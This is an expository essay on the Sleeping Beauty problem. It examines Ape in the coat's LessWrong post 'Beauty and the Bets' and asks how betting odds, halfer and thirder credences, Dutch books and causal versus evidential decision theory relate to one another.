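# Betting odds and credence in Sleeping Beauty: Ape in the coat's "Beauty and the Bets"

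## The Sleeping Beauty problem and why bets seem to favour one third

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory and epistemology. Beauty wakes up during an experiment, cannot tell whether she has already woken once during it, and has to say how confident she is that a coin landed Heads. Most writers defend either 1/2 or 1/3. One popular reason for preferring 1/3 is that it seems to lead to better bets. *Beauty and the Bets* (2024), a post by Ape in the coat on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this reason fails because a Beauty who answers 1/2 and a Beauty who answers 1/3 should accept exactly the same bets.

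### The experiment

Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) made the problem famous. In the version most people now use, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. They never tell her the day, so she can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday when she wakes. Beauty knows all these rules beforehand. The question is what her credence in Heads, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, should be when she wakes.

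The case predates Elga's paper. He credits the name to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had come across similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had also included it in a 1997 paper on decisions under imperfect memory, where they gave reasons for two different answers and chose neither. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), the mathematician Peter Winkler estimated that the literature had grown to about a hundred articles and judged that 1/3 had become the dominant answer. He based that judgment on his reading of the debate, not a count, but he quoted Joel Pust, who defends 1/2, conceding that most writers on the problem argue for 1/3.

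### The two answers

People who answer 1/2 are called halfers. They argue mainly that Beauty has no reason to change her credence when she wakes. On Sunday her credence in Heads is 1/2, since the coin is fair, and she already knows that she will wake at least once however it lands. Waking therefore gives her no new information.

Thirders, who answer 1/3, often begin by counting awakenings. If the experiment is run 100 times, Beauty will wake about 150 times, with about 50 awakenings after Heads and 100 after Tails. A third of her awakenings follow Heads, so thirders conclude that on any one of them she should give Heads a credence of 1/3.

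Elga has a more careful argument that doesn't rely on repeating the experiment. When Beauty wakes, she must be in one of three situations: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed Tails, she couldn't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should find the two Tails situations equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should find Heads and Tails equally likely. This is because the researchers could just as well wake her first and toss the coin on Monday night, which should make no difference to her credence, and she should give Heads 1/2 for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as Tails and Monday, so all three situations are equally likely and get 1/3 each.

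Elga agrees with halfers that Beauty gets no new information on waking, if new information means evidence that rules out some way the world might have been. He thinks her credence should change anyway, because her position in time is now relevant to how the coin landed. If today is Tuesday, the coin cannot have landed Heads. He also notes that his argument does not depend on betting, unlike a 1997 analysis of a similar problem by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. A thirder could therefore give up every argument from bets and still rely on Elga's two equalities.

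Halfers disagree about what Beauty should think if someone tells her that it is Monday. David Lewis, the first to challenge Elga, has her begin with a credence of 1/2 in Heads and 1/4 in each of the two Tails awakenings. Learning that it is Monday rules out the Tuesday awakening, which leaves 1/2 against 1/4, so a Lewisian halfer accepts that her credence in Heads rises to 2/3. Winkler calls this a hard position to maintain, for the reason Elga's argument brings out. If the toss takes place on Monday night, Beauty is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land Heads.

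A double halfer keeps the credence in Heads at 1/2 both before and after learning that it is Monday. This sounds more sensible, but it conflicts with the ordinary rules of probability. Heads is impossible on a Tuesday, so by those rules Beauty's credence in Heads equals her credence that it is Monday multiplied by her credence in Heads given Monday. If her credence in Heads is 1/2 both overall and given Monday, she must be certain that it is Monday, and she is not.

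Double halfers have tried to avoid this problem in several ways. Mikaël Cozic has suggested that the standard rule for revising credences does not apply here. Ape in the coat goes further in *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* (2024), the post just before the one on betting, and denies that "today is Monday" is an event with a probability at all. On Tails both awakenings happen in the same run of the experiment, whereas the possible outcomes of a random trial must exclude each other. The claim that a Monday awakening happens at some point in the experiment does have a probability, but that probability is 1, so learning it changes nothing. On this view "Tails and Monday" and "Tails and Tuesday" are two names for a single outcome, which has probability 1/2.

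Winkler has a more everyday case that separates the camps. A new sleeping pill works for half of those who take it. The other half wake once in the night, fall asleep again, and by morning have forgotten waking. Charlie has taken the pill and wakes in a room with blackout blinds, unable to tell night from morning. A thirder would say the probability that the pill worked is 1/3, rising to 1/2 if he opens the blinds and sees the sun. A double halfer would say it is 1/2 before and after. A Lewisian would say it rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

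### Two betting schemes

What Beauty should bet depends on how often the bet counts. In a per-awakening bet, the researchers offer the bet at every awakening and settle it each time she accepts. If the coin landed Tails and she accepts on both days, she wins or loses twice. In a per-experiment bet, the researchers also offer the bet at every awakening, but they settle it only once, whether she accepts once or twice.

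Under the second definition in *Beauty and the Bets*, Beauty can bet "only once per experiment". A reader asked in the comments whether she gets a single offer, and if so on which day, or an offer each day with only one of her answers counting. Ape in the coat replied that she gets the offer at every awakening, that agreeing once is enough and only one agreement counts, and that nobody picks a day at random. This matters because Beauty could learn something from a single offer. If the researchers made it only on Mondays, for example, she would know the day when she heard it, and a thirder who knows that it is Monday gives Heads 1/2. She learns nothing from an offer made at every awakening.

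The post states its results as odds. The first number is the amount the loser pays if the coin landed Tails, and the second is the amount the loser pays if it landed Heads. At odds of 1:2, someone who bets on Heads wins $2 if the coin landed Heads and loses $1 if it landed Tails, while someone who bets on Tails loses $2 on Heads and wins $1 on Tails.

For a bet that happens once, these odds translate into credences. A person whose credence in Heads is p breaks even at odds of a:b when p × b = (1 − p) × a, which gives p = a/(a + b). Someone indifferent at 1:1 therefore has a credence of 1/2, and someone indifferent at 1:2 has a credence of 1/3, which is why people came to call 1:2 "thirder odds". The translation assumes that the bet counts the same number of times however the coin lands, but a per-awakening bet in Sleeping Beauty counts once on Heads and twice on Tails.

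### The betting argument for one third

Suppose the researchers offer Beauty a per-awakening bet that pays her $12 if the coin landed Heads and costs her $10 if it landed Tails. In the notation above, the odds are 10:12, or 5:6. Beauty knows that she will be offered the bet every time she wakes.

A halfer who considers only the bet in front of her expects to gain 1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $10 = $1, so she accepts. A Tuesday awakening gives her no reason to think differently, so she accepts then too. Over the whole experiment, she wins $12 on Heads but loses $10 twice on Tails. Her average return is therefore 1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $20 = −$4, even though each bet looks favourable when she considers it.

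A thirder does the same sum with her own credences and gets 1/3 × $12 − 2/3 × $10, or about −$2.67, so she refuses the bet. Her figure is also the long-run average per awakening. In 100 experiments, someone who always accepted would win $600 over 50 Heads awakenings and lose $1,000 over 100 Tails awakenings, a net loss of $400 over 150 awakenings, or about $2.67 each.

Winkler makes the same argument with a bet on Tails, in which Beauty loses $3 on Heads and gains $2 on Tails each time she bets. The thirder accepts and finishes $4 ahead on Tails or $3 behind on Heads, while the halfer calculates an expected loss and refuses. So a halfer who considers each bet separately can take bets that lose money or pass up bets that make it.

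Halfers can reply that they need not be so short-sighted. Beauty knows the rules, so she could work out on Sunday which policy pays best and then stick to it. Winkler agrees that she could do this whatever her credences were, but he argues that "her credences ought to be reliable guides", and that a credence she has to correct before acting on it is a poor one to have. Much of the later dispute is about whether counting the second Tails bet corrects the credence or is just part of describing the bet properly.

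The argument also depends heavily on the scheme. Here is what always accepting the $12/$10 bet brings in under each of them:

| How the bet settles | If Heads | If Tails | Average per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per awakening | +$12 | −$20 | −$4 |
| Per experiment | +$12 | −$10 | +$1 |

In the bottom row, the halfer's simple sum gives the right answer. The thirder goes wrong if she carries her −$2.67 over unchanged and refuses a bet worth $1 per experiment, though Ape in the coat thinks she can avoid this mistake by reconsidering what the bet is worth to her. Taken at face value, the simple argument therefore supports 1/3 when the bet pays at every awakening and 1/2 when it pays once. A thirder who relies on bets needs some further reason to think that the first scheme, rather than the second, reveals what Beauty believes.

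### The post and its two targets

Ape in the coat published *Beauty and the Bets* on 27 March 2024 as the ninth post in a series on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist or are awake at a particular time. The series opens with *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, which accuses anthropic reasoners of sliding between a modest claim, that the answers follow from a particular way of scoring, and a wild one, that amnesia drugs or copies of one's mind give a person something like psychic power over reality. Ape in the coat considers the probability settled at 1/2 by the eighth post, and turns to bets as a separate matter in the ninth. Readers who search for the title may first find the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's 2004 paper of the same name, which defends 1/3 using a set of bets that would guarantee a halfer a loss.

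The post sets out to correct two beliefs. The first is that Beauty should switch between 1/2 and 1/3 according to how the bets pay. Ape in the coat found it in the LessWrong wiki, which advised her to act as if the probability were one half when bets pay once per experiment and one third when they pay once per awakening. (A more guarded version of the wiki page, *Sleeping Beauty Paradox*, presents both recommendations as matters of debate.) Ape in the coat accepts this as a quick way to find the right odds, but not as an account of what Beauty should believe, because the payout rule is no evidence about how the coin landed. If the researchers told Beauty halfway through an awakening that they had changed the rule, she might want to change her bet, but she would have learned nothing about the coin. And if Beauty had to adopt a different credence whenever the payouts changed, that would count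 against 1/2 being the correct one.

The second belief is that halfers end up betting at thirder odds, and that this vindicates the thirders because a halfer's probability of 1/2 seems meaningless if she bets as though it were 1/3. Ape in the coat agrees that a halfer who reasons correctly treats 1:2 as the break-even odds for a per-awakening bet, but rejects the idea that these odds belong to thirders. The post explains the name as a historical accident. For a long time people associated the answer 1/2 with Lewis's model, so when they compared it with the thirder models they named one set of odds after each side. Ape in the coat holds that Lewis's model gets the odds wrong and never fairly represented the halfer position, and that a double halfer can arrive at 1:2 while her credence in Heads stays at 1/2 throughout.

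## How the post gets the same odds from both credences

To show that a halfer can reach 1:2 without changing her credence, *Beauty and the Bets* works out the break-even odds four times, once for each pairing of a credence with a betting scheme. Every calculation uses the same formula for the expected value of a bet on an event X:

E(X) = P(X)U(X) − Σ P(Yᵢ)U(Yᵢ)

P is probability and U is utility, which here means the money that changes hands. The Yᵢ are the outcomes on which the bet loses. Beauty multiplies what she would win by the probability of winning, then subtracts each possible loss multiplied by its probability. She breaks even when the result is zero.

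### The four calculations

Suppose Beauty bets on Heads at odds of t:h. Each time the bet settles, she wins h on Heads or loses t on Tails.

| Credence in Heads | How the bet settles | Expected value set to zero | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Per awakening | (1/3)h − (1/3)t − (1/3)t = 0, so h = 2t | 1:2 |
| 1/3 | Per experiment | (1/3)h − (1/3)t = 0, so h = t | 1:1 |
| 1/2 | Per awakening | (1/2)h − (1/2)(2t) = 0, so h = 2t | 1:2 |
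| 1/2 | Per experiment | (1/2)h − (1/2)t = 0, so h = t | 1:1 |

The thirder gives 1/3 to each of the three situations she might be in. In a per-awakening bet, she loses t in both Tails situations, so she subtracts it twice. A per-experiment bet settles only once, so she loses t at one of the two Tails awakenings and nothing at the other. She doesn't need to know which, because both have probability 1/3 and their losses add up to t either way.

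The double halfer treats Tails as a single outcome with probability 1/2. If it occurs, a per-awakening bet costs her 2t and a per-experiment bet costs her t.

For the $12/$10 bet, the thirder calculates an average per awakening and the halfer an average per experiment. Beauty wakes 1.5 times per experiment on average, so multiplying the thirder's figure by 1.5 gives the halfer's. When the bet pays per awakening, the thirder gets −$2.67 and the halfer, who counts both Tails losses, gets −$4. When it pays per experiment, the thirder gets (1/3) × $12 − (1/3) × $10, or about $0.67, and the halfer gets $1.

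The two expected values always differ by a factor of 1.5, so they have the same sign, and halfers and thirders accept the same bets. They also agree if Beauty wakes more often. With ten awakenings on Tails, a thirder's credence in Heads falls to 1/11, while Ape in the coat accepts in the comments that a halfer would have to count the Tails payoff ten times. Both break even at 1:10.

### What the odds leave open

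People who disagree about how likely something is will usually disagree about bets on it too, because the terms of the bet fix what each result is worth. In Sleeping Beauty, thirders and halfers also disagree about how to count the second Tails awakening. A thirder counts it in the probabilities, as an extra situation with probability 1/3, while a halfer counts it in the utilities, as a second loss of $10. Whether to take the bet depends only on probability multiplied by utility, so nobody can tell from Beauty's bets alone which of the two she has adjusted.

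*Beauty and the Bets* compares the per-awakening scheme to a wager on an ordinary coin toss where the players must repeat the bet if the coin lands Tails. The break-even odds there are also 1:2, even though the coin is fair. A thirder can accept the arithmetic but reject the comparison, because the gambler decides once and the bet is repeated automatically, whereas Beauty makes a new decision each time she wakes.

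Ape in the coat concludes that giving the right betting odds is necessary for a credence to be correct, but not sufficient. (The post says "a required but not a necessary condition", but evidently means this.) The idea that credences and betting odds can differ in such cases is older than the post. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post that also defends halfers, cites a 2006 paper by Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb for the idea, but disagrees with it.

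Lewis's model seems to fail this test. A Lewisian halfer gives Heads 1/2 and each Tails awakening 1/4. For a per-awakening bet, where she loses t at each Tails awakening, she breaks even when (1/2)h = (1/4)t + (1/4)t, which gives 1:1. She will therefore accept odds slightly better than 1:1 and lose money over many experiments. For a per-experiment bet, where she loses t at only one Tails awakening, she gets (1/2)h = (1/4)t, or 2:1, which is also wrong.

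But the Lewisian fails only if she has to value each awakening separately. She could instead reason that if she accepts now, she will also accept on the other day, and so count the total Tails loss at each awakening. She then gets the correct odds for both bets: (1/2)h = (1/4)(2t) + (1/4)(2t), or 1:2, for a per-awakening bet, and (1/2)h = (1/4)t + (1/4)t, or 1:1, for a per-experiment bet. The double halfer already counts the losses from both days together, so it is hard to see why the Lewisian may not do the same. Requiring correct odds therefore rules out even less than the post suggests.

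### Is "today is Monday" an event?

Ape in the coat needs some other reason to put the second awakening into the utilities, and takes it from *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, which claims that the two Tails awakenings are a single outcome. A sample space lists the possible results of a trial, exactly one of which occurs. If the trial is the whole experiment, the two awakenings can't be separate entries, because both happen if the coin lands Tails.

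The word "today" causes the same trouble. In a version where Beauty wakes only once, on a day the researchers pick at random if the coin lands Tails, "Today is Monday" is either true or false for the whole run. In the original experiment, if the coin lands Tails, the statement is true at one awakening and false at the next, so Ape in the coat says it has no probability.

Ape in the coat still allows some probabilities about what day it is. On this account, someone who loses track of the day of the week can give each day 1/7, because such lapses are rare and could happen on any day. That reasoning would fail if forgetting the day once guaranteed forgetting it on the next six days too.

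The post also compares two simulations. One runs the experiment many times and lists every awakening in order, and the other draws awakenings at random from Elga's three situations. Each situation makes up about a third of both lists, but a reader could easily tell them apart, because in the first list every "Tails and Tuesday" comes straight after a "Tails and Monday". So independent draws from Elga's model don't reproduce the order of the awakenings. It is less clear that this is a problem for thirders, since Elga's numbers are meant for a single awakening and Beauty never sees the list.

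A short proof in the comments has a similar gap. Ape in the coat shows that if one event always follows another, and never happens without it, the two can't be mutually exclusive. This holds for "Beauty wakes on Monday at some point" and "Beauty wakes on Tuesday at some point", but thirders are talking about "it is Monday now" and "it is Tuesday now", which are never true together.

Philosophers usually call such possibilities centred worlds. A centred world is a way the world might be, with a particular person and time picked out in it. Ape in the coat traces this practice to a 1979 paper by David Lewis and complains that Lewis more or less asked "Why not?" and extended probability to centred worlds without doing the mathematics.

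JBlack, a commenter on Ape in the coat's sequel, *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2024), offered a construction that partly answers this complaint. It labels every possible occasion on which someone asks Beauty for her credence with the day and the result of the toss. There are four combinations, and Heads on a Tuesday gets probability zero because the rules exclude it. The combinations are mutually exclusive because each occasion falls on either Monday or Tuesday. Beauty can then give the other three any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the result is an ordinary probability space. Elga's three thirds qualify, but so do Lewis's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the construction allows the thirder's answer without showing that it is correct.

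Ape in the coat replied that any non-empty set can be the sample space of some problem, but that this one belongs to a different problem, in which Beauty wakes on only one of the two days. In Sleeping Beauty, exactly one outcome must occur in each run of the experiment. JBlack had also raised a simpler case with no coin, in which Beauty always wakes on both days and can't tell them apart. Most people would say that her credence that today is Monday should be 1/2. Ape in the coat accepted that, on the whole-experiment view, she has no coherent credence that today is Monday. She can only assign probabilities to a Monday awakening happening and to a Tuesday awakening happening, and both are 1.

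That is a lot to accept, and the axioms of probability don't require anyone to accept it, since they don't specify what counts as a single trial. A commenter on *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* made much the same objection, that Elga's model contradicts none of the axioms. Ape in the coat can insist that the trial is the whole experiment, which is natural if the question is how often experiments like this one produce Heads. If the question is what Beauty should believe when she wakes, a thirder can just as naturally take the trial to be the awakening.

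Beauty could still make sensible decisions without a probability for "today is Monday". In the same exchange, Ape in the coat works out a bet that today is Monday using the probability that each awakening happens, which is 1 for Monday and 1/2 for Tuesday. She breaks even if she wins half as much on Monday as she loses on Tuesday. A thirder assigns 2/3 to Monday and 1/3 to Tuesday and gets the same terms.

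The method also works for less artificial choices. Suppose Beauty wakes next to a muffin that will give her a stomach ache if it is Monday but not if it is Tuesday. A thirder eats it if the pleasure is worth more than two-thirds of the ache. A halfer who adds up the pleasure and pain over the whole experiment expects the pleasure 1.5 times and the ache once, so she follows the same rule. She acts as if her credence in Monday were 2/3, although she denies having any credence in Monday.

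### Weighted probability

Ape in the coat calls the thirder's 1/3 a "weighted probability" rather than a probability. The sequel introduces the idea with coloured balls and no amnesia. Someone tosses a fair coin and gives you a blue ball if it lands Heads, or a blue ball and then a red one if it lands Tails. You are certain to get a blue ball and have a 1/2 chance of a red one. These probabilities add up to 1.5 because you can get both balls in the same run. Dividing each by 1.5 gives weighted probabilities of 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red.

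Half of the blue balls come after Heads, so Heads has a weighted probability of 1/3 although the coin is fair. Replacing the balls with awakenings gives Elga's model.

Weighted probabilities, written P′, need matching weighted utilities, written U′. The sequel defines them as

U′(X) = P(X)U(X) / P′(X)

which guarantees that P′U′ = PU. Take the $12/$10 bet again, paid per awakening. The halfer's utilities are $12 for Heads and $20 for Tails. The weighted ones are (1/2 × $12)/(1/3) = $18 and (1/2 × $20)/(2/3) = $15. The weighted expected value is then 1/3 × $18 − 2/3 × $15 = −$4, as before.

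On this account, "the probability of Heads is 1/2" and "the weighted probability of Heads is 1/3" mean the same thing, and Ape in the coat calls the remaining disagreement "purely semantic". The account also implies that Elga got the weighted probabilities right and Lewis did not. But Ape in the coat also says that weighted probabilities "do not represent the credence that a rational agent should have". That is a claim about what Beauty should believe, which we can't settle by translating between the two vocabularies.

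Calling the thirder's numbers "weighted probabilities" doesn't settle the dispute either. Over the three awakenings, they are never negative and add up to 1, so they are mathematically ordinary. For this reason, the commenter JBlack objected that thirders need no new kind of probability space. Duschkopf, another commenter, defended the sequel's construction because it yields exactly the thirder's numbers, but added that "Math is not a judge of our assumptions here". On Duschkopf's view, the two sides differ over whether treating Monday and Tuesday as exclusive fits Beauty's real situation. I think Duschkopf is right about where they disagree, and the disagreement is smaller than the post's talk of a single mathematically correct answer implies.

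### Is it only a matter of definitions?

One commenter on *Beauty and the Bets* thought there was no dispute left, because everybody agrees on the best number for Beauty to give once someone specifies how her answers earn money. The commenter compared arguing over which number is the "probability" to arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it, and said people should use two different words.

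Ape in the coat answered that some of the questions are substantive, such as whether waking gives Beauty evidence and whether the two Tails awakenings exclude each other. On this view, probabilities should follow her evidence, and what she cares about belongs in the utilities. Still, the two positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* had already allowed that the two sides are "just using different definitions", provided thirders don't claim to predict the toss better than chance. The sequel also supplied the second word the commenter had asked for.

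Thirders have their own reason to think the choice of word matters. A credence is supposed to work with one standard rule for every decision, which is to multiply the value of each possible result of the choice by its probability and add the products. When Beauty wakes, she chooses for that awakening only, and she could in principle choose differently on the other day. For the $12/$10 per-awakening bet, the rule gives the right decision with a credence of 1/3 and the wrong one with 1/2. The halfer avoids the mistake by including money from her choice on the other day. In the thirder's view, the halfer has used a non-standard rule to correct for a wrong probability, so her success is no evidence that the probability is 1/2.

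Some thirders argue that the rule favours 1/3 even when Beauty is paid only once. Suppose she guesses the toss at each awakening. At the end she gains $1 if she guessed right and loses $1 if she guessed wrong, but gets nothing if she woke twice and gave different answers. On Heads, a right guess is worth $2 more than a wrong one. On Tails, it is worth only $1 more, because it changes her payoff from −$1 to $0 or from $0 to $1, depending on her other guess. A thirder values guessing Heads over Tails at 1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $1 = $0. She is right to be indifferent, since always guessing Heads and always guessing Tails both average $0. With a credence of 1/2, the same calculation gives 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.50, so a halfer who used it would pay a small fee to guess Heads even though doing so wouldn't raise her average winnings.

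A double halfer would instead compare the two policies over the whole experiment, find that each has an average gain of zero, and keep her money. The example therefore works only against a halfer who combines a credence of 1/2 with valuing each awakening separately.

That habit doesn't always serve the thirder well either. In the post's per-experiment bet, one acceptance is enough, so the value of accepting now depends on what Beauty does on the other day. With the $12/$10 bet, if she expects to refuse at any other awakening, accepting now is worth 1/3 × $12 − 2/3 × $10, or −$2.67, so she refuses. If she expects to accept, her other acceptance already places the bet on Tails, so accepting now loses nothing more and is worth 1/3 × $12 = $4. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, but only the policy of accepting earns the $1 per experiment, and she can't find that out by considering one awakening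 alone.

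## What this does to decision-theoretic arguments for one third

The two main theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), disagree about whether Beauty should count her bet at the other awakening. CDT values an act by what it causes. Because of the drug, her choice on Monday has no effect on her choice on Tuesday, so under CDT only the bet she is now making matters. EDT values an act by what Beauty should expect to happen, given that she does it. She is in the same state of mind at both awakenings, so if she accepts now, she should expect to accept on the other day too, and under EDT she counts both bets. The best-known betting argument for 1/3 works against a halfer who follows CDT but not one who follows EDT.

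### Hitchcock's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. The halfer who takes the $12/$10 bet at every awakening loses money on average, but she still comes out ahead if the coin lands Heads. Hitchcock's 2004 paper, also called *Beauty and the Bets*, adds a bet on Sunday so that she loses either way. The computer scientist Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, tabulates the payoffs, given here in dollars:

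| Bet | If Heads | If Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, once | −$15 | +$15 |
| At each awakening | +$10 | −$10 |
| Total if Beauty accepts every bet | −$5 | −$5 |

On Tails she wins $15 and then loses $10 twice.

A CDT halfer considers each of these bets fair, so she will want them on slightly better terms. Suppose the Sunday bet loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails, and each awakening bet wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. She accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands. She may do so even if she foresees the loss. If she is sure that she accepts on the other day, then on waking, leaving the Sunday bet aside, she values accepting at 1/2 × $11 − 1/2 × $18 = −$3.50 and refusing at −1/2 × $9 = −$4.50, so she accepts because it is $1 better.

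The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't, so he could sleep and lose his memory along with her and still offer the right bets. Hitchcock describes and rejects a similar trap for thirders, in which the bookmaker must know more than Beauty. On Sunday the thirder pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on Heads, and on Monday she pays $20 for one that returns $30 on Tails. She loses $5 however the coin lands, but only if the bookmaker makes the second offer on Monday and never on Tuesday. A thirder who knew about this restriction could tell from the offer that it was Monday, and would refuse.

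Frank Arntzenius had already given the halfer's reply in 2002, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust applied it to Hitchcock's bets in 2008. Under EDT, a halfer offered the awakening bet stands to win $10 on Heads or lose $20 on Tails. Her expected loss is $5, so she declines the bet and the Dutch book fails.

The halfer in Ape in the coat's *Beauty and the Bets* also counts both Tails losses when she decides about one bet. The post doesn't mention CDT or EDT, but it takes one of its examples from Rachael Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), which analyses this difference between the two theories.

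Draper and Pust also found a Dutch book that EDT can't prevent, though it works only against Lewisian halfers. Suppose Beauty takes an even bet of $8 on Tails on Sunday. On Monday, the bookmaker tells her what day it is, then offers a second bet that wins $6 on Heads and loses $10 on Tails. A Lewisian's credence in Heads is now 2/3, so she values this bet at 2/3 × $6 − 1/3 × $10, or about $0.67, and accepts. She then loses $2 overall however the coin lands. With the usual bets, a Lewisian avoids bad odds by counting the bets at both awakenings, but here she bets at only one awakening. A double halfer still gives Heads 1/2 on Monday and refuses the second bet.

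### Four combinations of credence and decision rule

The break-even odds for a per-awakening bet therefore depend on two things, Beauty's credence and her decision rule. Yamada, in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, derives all four combinations. In the notation used here, with the Tails amount first, they are:

| Credence in Heads | CDT: count this bet only | EDT: count both Tails bets |
|---|---|---|
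| 1/3 | 1:2 | 1:4 |
| 1/2 | 1:1 | 1:2 |

The top-right figure comes from (1/3)h = (2/3)(2t), or h = 4t. An EDT thirder bets as if her credence in Heads were 1/5, because she counts the second awakening once in her credence and again in her losses. She would refuse a bet that wins $30 on Heads and loses $10 at each Tails awakening, although accepting it every time would earn her an average of $5 per experiment.

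Briggs has a Dutch book against her too. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins $15 on Heads and loses $15 on Tails. At each awakening she can take another that loses $20 on Heads and wins $5 on Tails. She would win the second bet twice on Tails, so she values it at 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0. She therefore accepts if the terms are slightly better, and loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

Briggs also proved that the two combinations with the right odds, EDT halfer and CDT thirder, are equivalent in general, provided Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. If a possible world contains N awakenings, an EDT halfer multiplies the payoff in that world by N and a CDT thirder multiplies the world's probability by N, so the product of probability and payoff includes N once either way. An EDT thirder multiplies by N twice, and a CDT halfer doesn't multiply by it at all. With ten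 awakenings on Tails, the right odds are 1:10, but the EDT thirder would break even at 1:100 and the CDT halfer at 1:1.

The post's claim that halfers and thirders should accept the same bets therefore needs a qualification. They agree if the thirder follows CDT and the halfer follows EDT, or something that works like it. If both follow the same theory, they disagree about per-awakening bets.

Neither EDT nor CDT readily gives the post's thirder her 1:1 odds for a per-experiment bet. Under EDT she would expect to lose t on Tails whichever day it is, so she would solve (1/3)h = (2/3)t and get 1:2. Under CDT she gets 1:1 only if she thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse at the other awakening, which is an odd belief if she has just worked out what to do.

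### Does the post justify its choice?

The post counts both Tails losses because it treats the two awakenings as one outcome and the bet as similar to a repeated wager. These are good reasons for someone choosing a plan on Sunday. Adopting a plan to accept causes Beauty to accept both times if the coin lands Tails, so CDT and EDT assign the plan the same value. Halfers and thirders also agree on Sunday that the probability of Heads is 1/2, so both arrive at betting odds of 1:2.

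When Beauty wakes, she decides about one bet. If the coin landed Tails, accepting costs her t more than refusing, whichever day it is. A CDT halfer can reason this way without giving "today is Monday" any probability, so she could accept everything the post says about that sentence and still break even at 1:1. To break even at 1:2 instead, she needs EDT or a principle that she should stick to the plan that looked best on Sunday, and the post argues for neither.

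Yamada, who favours the double-halfer position, says thirders have a similar gap to fill. A thirder needs CDT to reach 1:2, but the usual evidence that 1:2 is correct comes from long-run totals and Dutch books, which add up the results of several separate decisions. CDT treats results that a decision doesn't cause as irrelevant to it. Its supporters rely on this in Newcomb's problem. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so they recommend taking both, even though people who do so usually end up poorer. Yamada argues that they can't then criticise a CDT halfer for losing money across three bets when none of the bets causes the others.

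I think this is only partly right. A causal decision theorist can consistently say on Sunday that she wants credences that will lead her to carry out the best plan, because she can choose the plan then. But she can't say that each awakening bet is a mistake because of the other bet.

In Yamada's second method, Beauty should choose her odds as if it were Monday, because if it is Tuesday, the coin landed Tails and she has lost the bet at any odds. A double halfer then gives Heads 1/2, counts both Tails losses, and gets 1:2 again. A thirder also gets 1:2, but she gets 1:4 if she counts both losses without supposing that it is Monday. A Lewisian gets 1:1 with that supposition and 1:2 without it. Yamada suspects that the thirder and Lewisian views are incoherent because each gives two different answers. However, the argument assumes that the bookmaker keeps improving the offer until Beauty accepts.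 If she can refuse, her choice on Tuesday matters, because refusing saves her money.

Bradley and Leitgeb separated betting odds from credences long before the post did, and used the distinction to question Dutch book arguments in *When betting odds and credences come apart* (2006). Yamada agrees with them but thinks their presentation makes the effect seem to require a peculiar state of knowledge. An ordinary subsidy can produce it. Suppose the government refunds half of every losing bet. Someone who stakes $10 on a fair coin now loses only $5, so she breaks even if a win pays $5, and she can accept those terms while certain that the coin is fair. In Sleeping Beauty, the second bet when the coin lands Tails works like a tax on losers instead.

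Bradley and Leitgeb's point shows that we can't infer a credence of 1/3 directly from 1:2 odds. It doesn't settle whether Beauty should count the other bet as part of the cost of this one, a question on which CDT and EDT disagree.

### When a thirder can consider each awakening separately

Thirders can cite a more general result than any single Dutch book. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, considers what he calls additive games. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself, such as what day it is for me now.) In an additive game, Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows later, and each action adds its own amount to her total payoff whatever she does at other awakenings. Per-awakening bets are additive, but per-experiment bets aren't, because accepting a second time adds nothing.

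Conitzer proved that a CDT thirder who chooses the best action at each awakening always maximises her expected total, as calculated before the experiment. A CDT halfer sometimes fails to, as in his example where Beauty presses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays $3 if the coin landed Heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed Tails. The halfer presses Left and averages $1.50 per experiment, while the thirder presses Right and averages $2.

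The proof first splits Beauty's expected total into contributions from each possible awakening. Each contribution is what her action pays at that awakening, weighted by the probability of the toss that leads to it. In the standard experiment, each of the three awakenings therefore has a weight of 1/2. A thirder's credences are these weights divided by their sum, 3/2, which gives 1/3 each. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which action is best. The same is true for any group of awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart. When she can tell some apart, she maximises each group's contribution separately. A halfer who splits the probability of Tails between its two awakenings gives them 1/4 each and Heads 1/2, so she gives the Tails awakenings too little weight.

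So nobody can make a Dutch book against a CDT thirder using additive bets that she knows about in advance, as long as she gets the same offer at awakenings she can't tell apart. She could refuse every bet and lose nothing, which means that choices that guaranteed a loss could not maximise her expected total.

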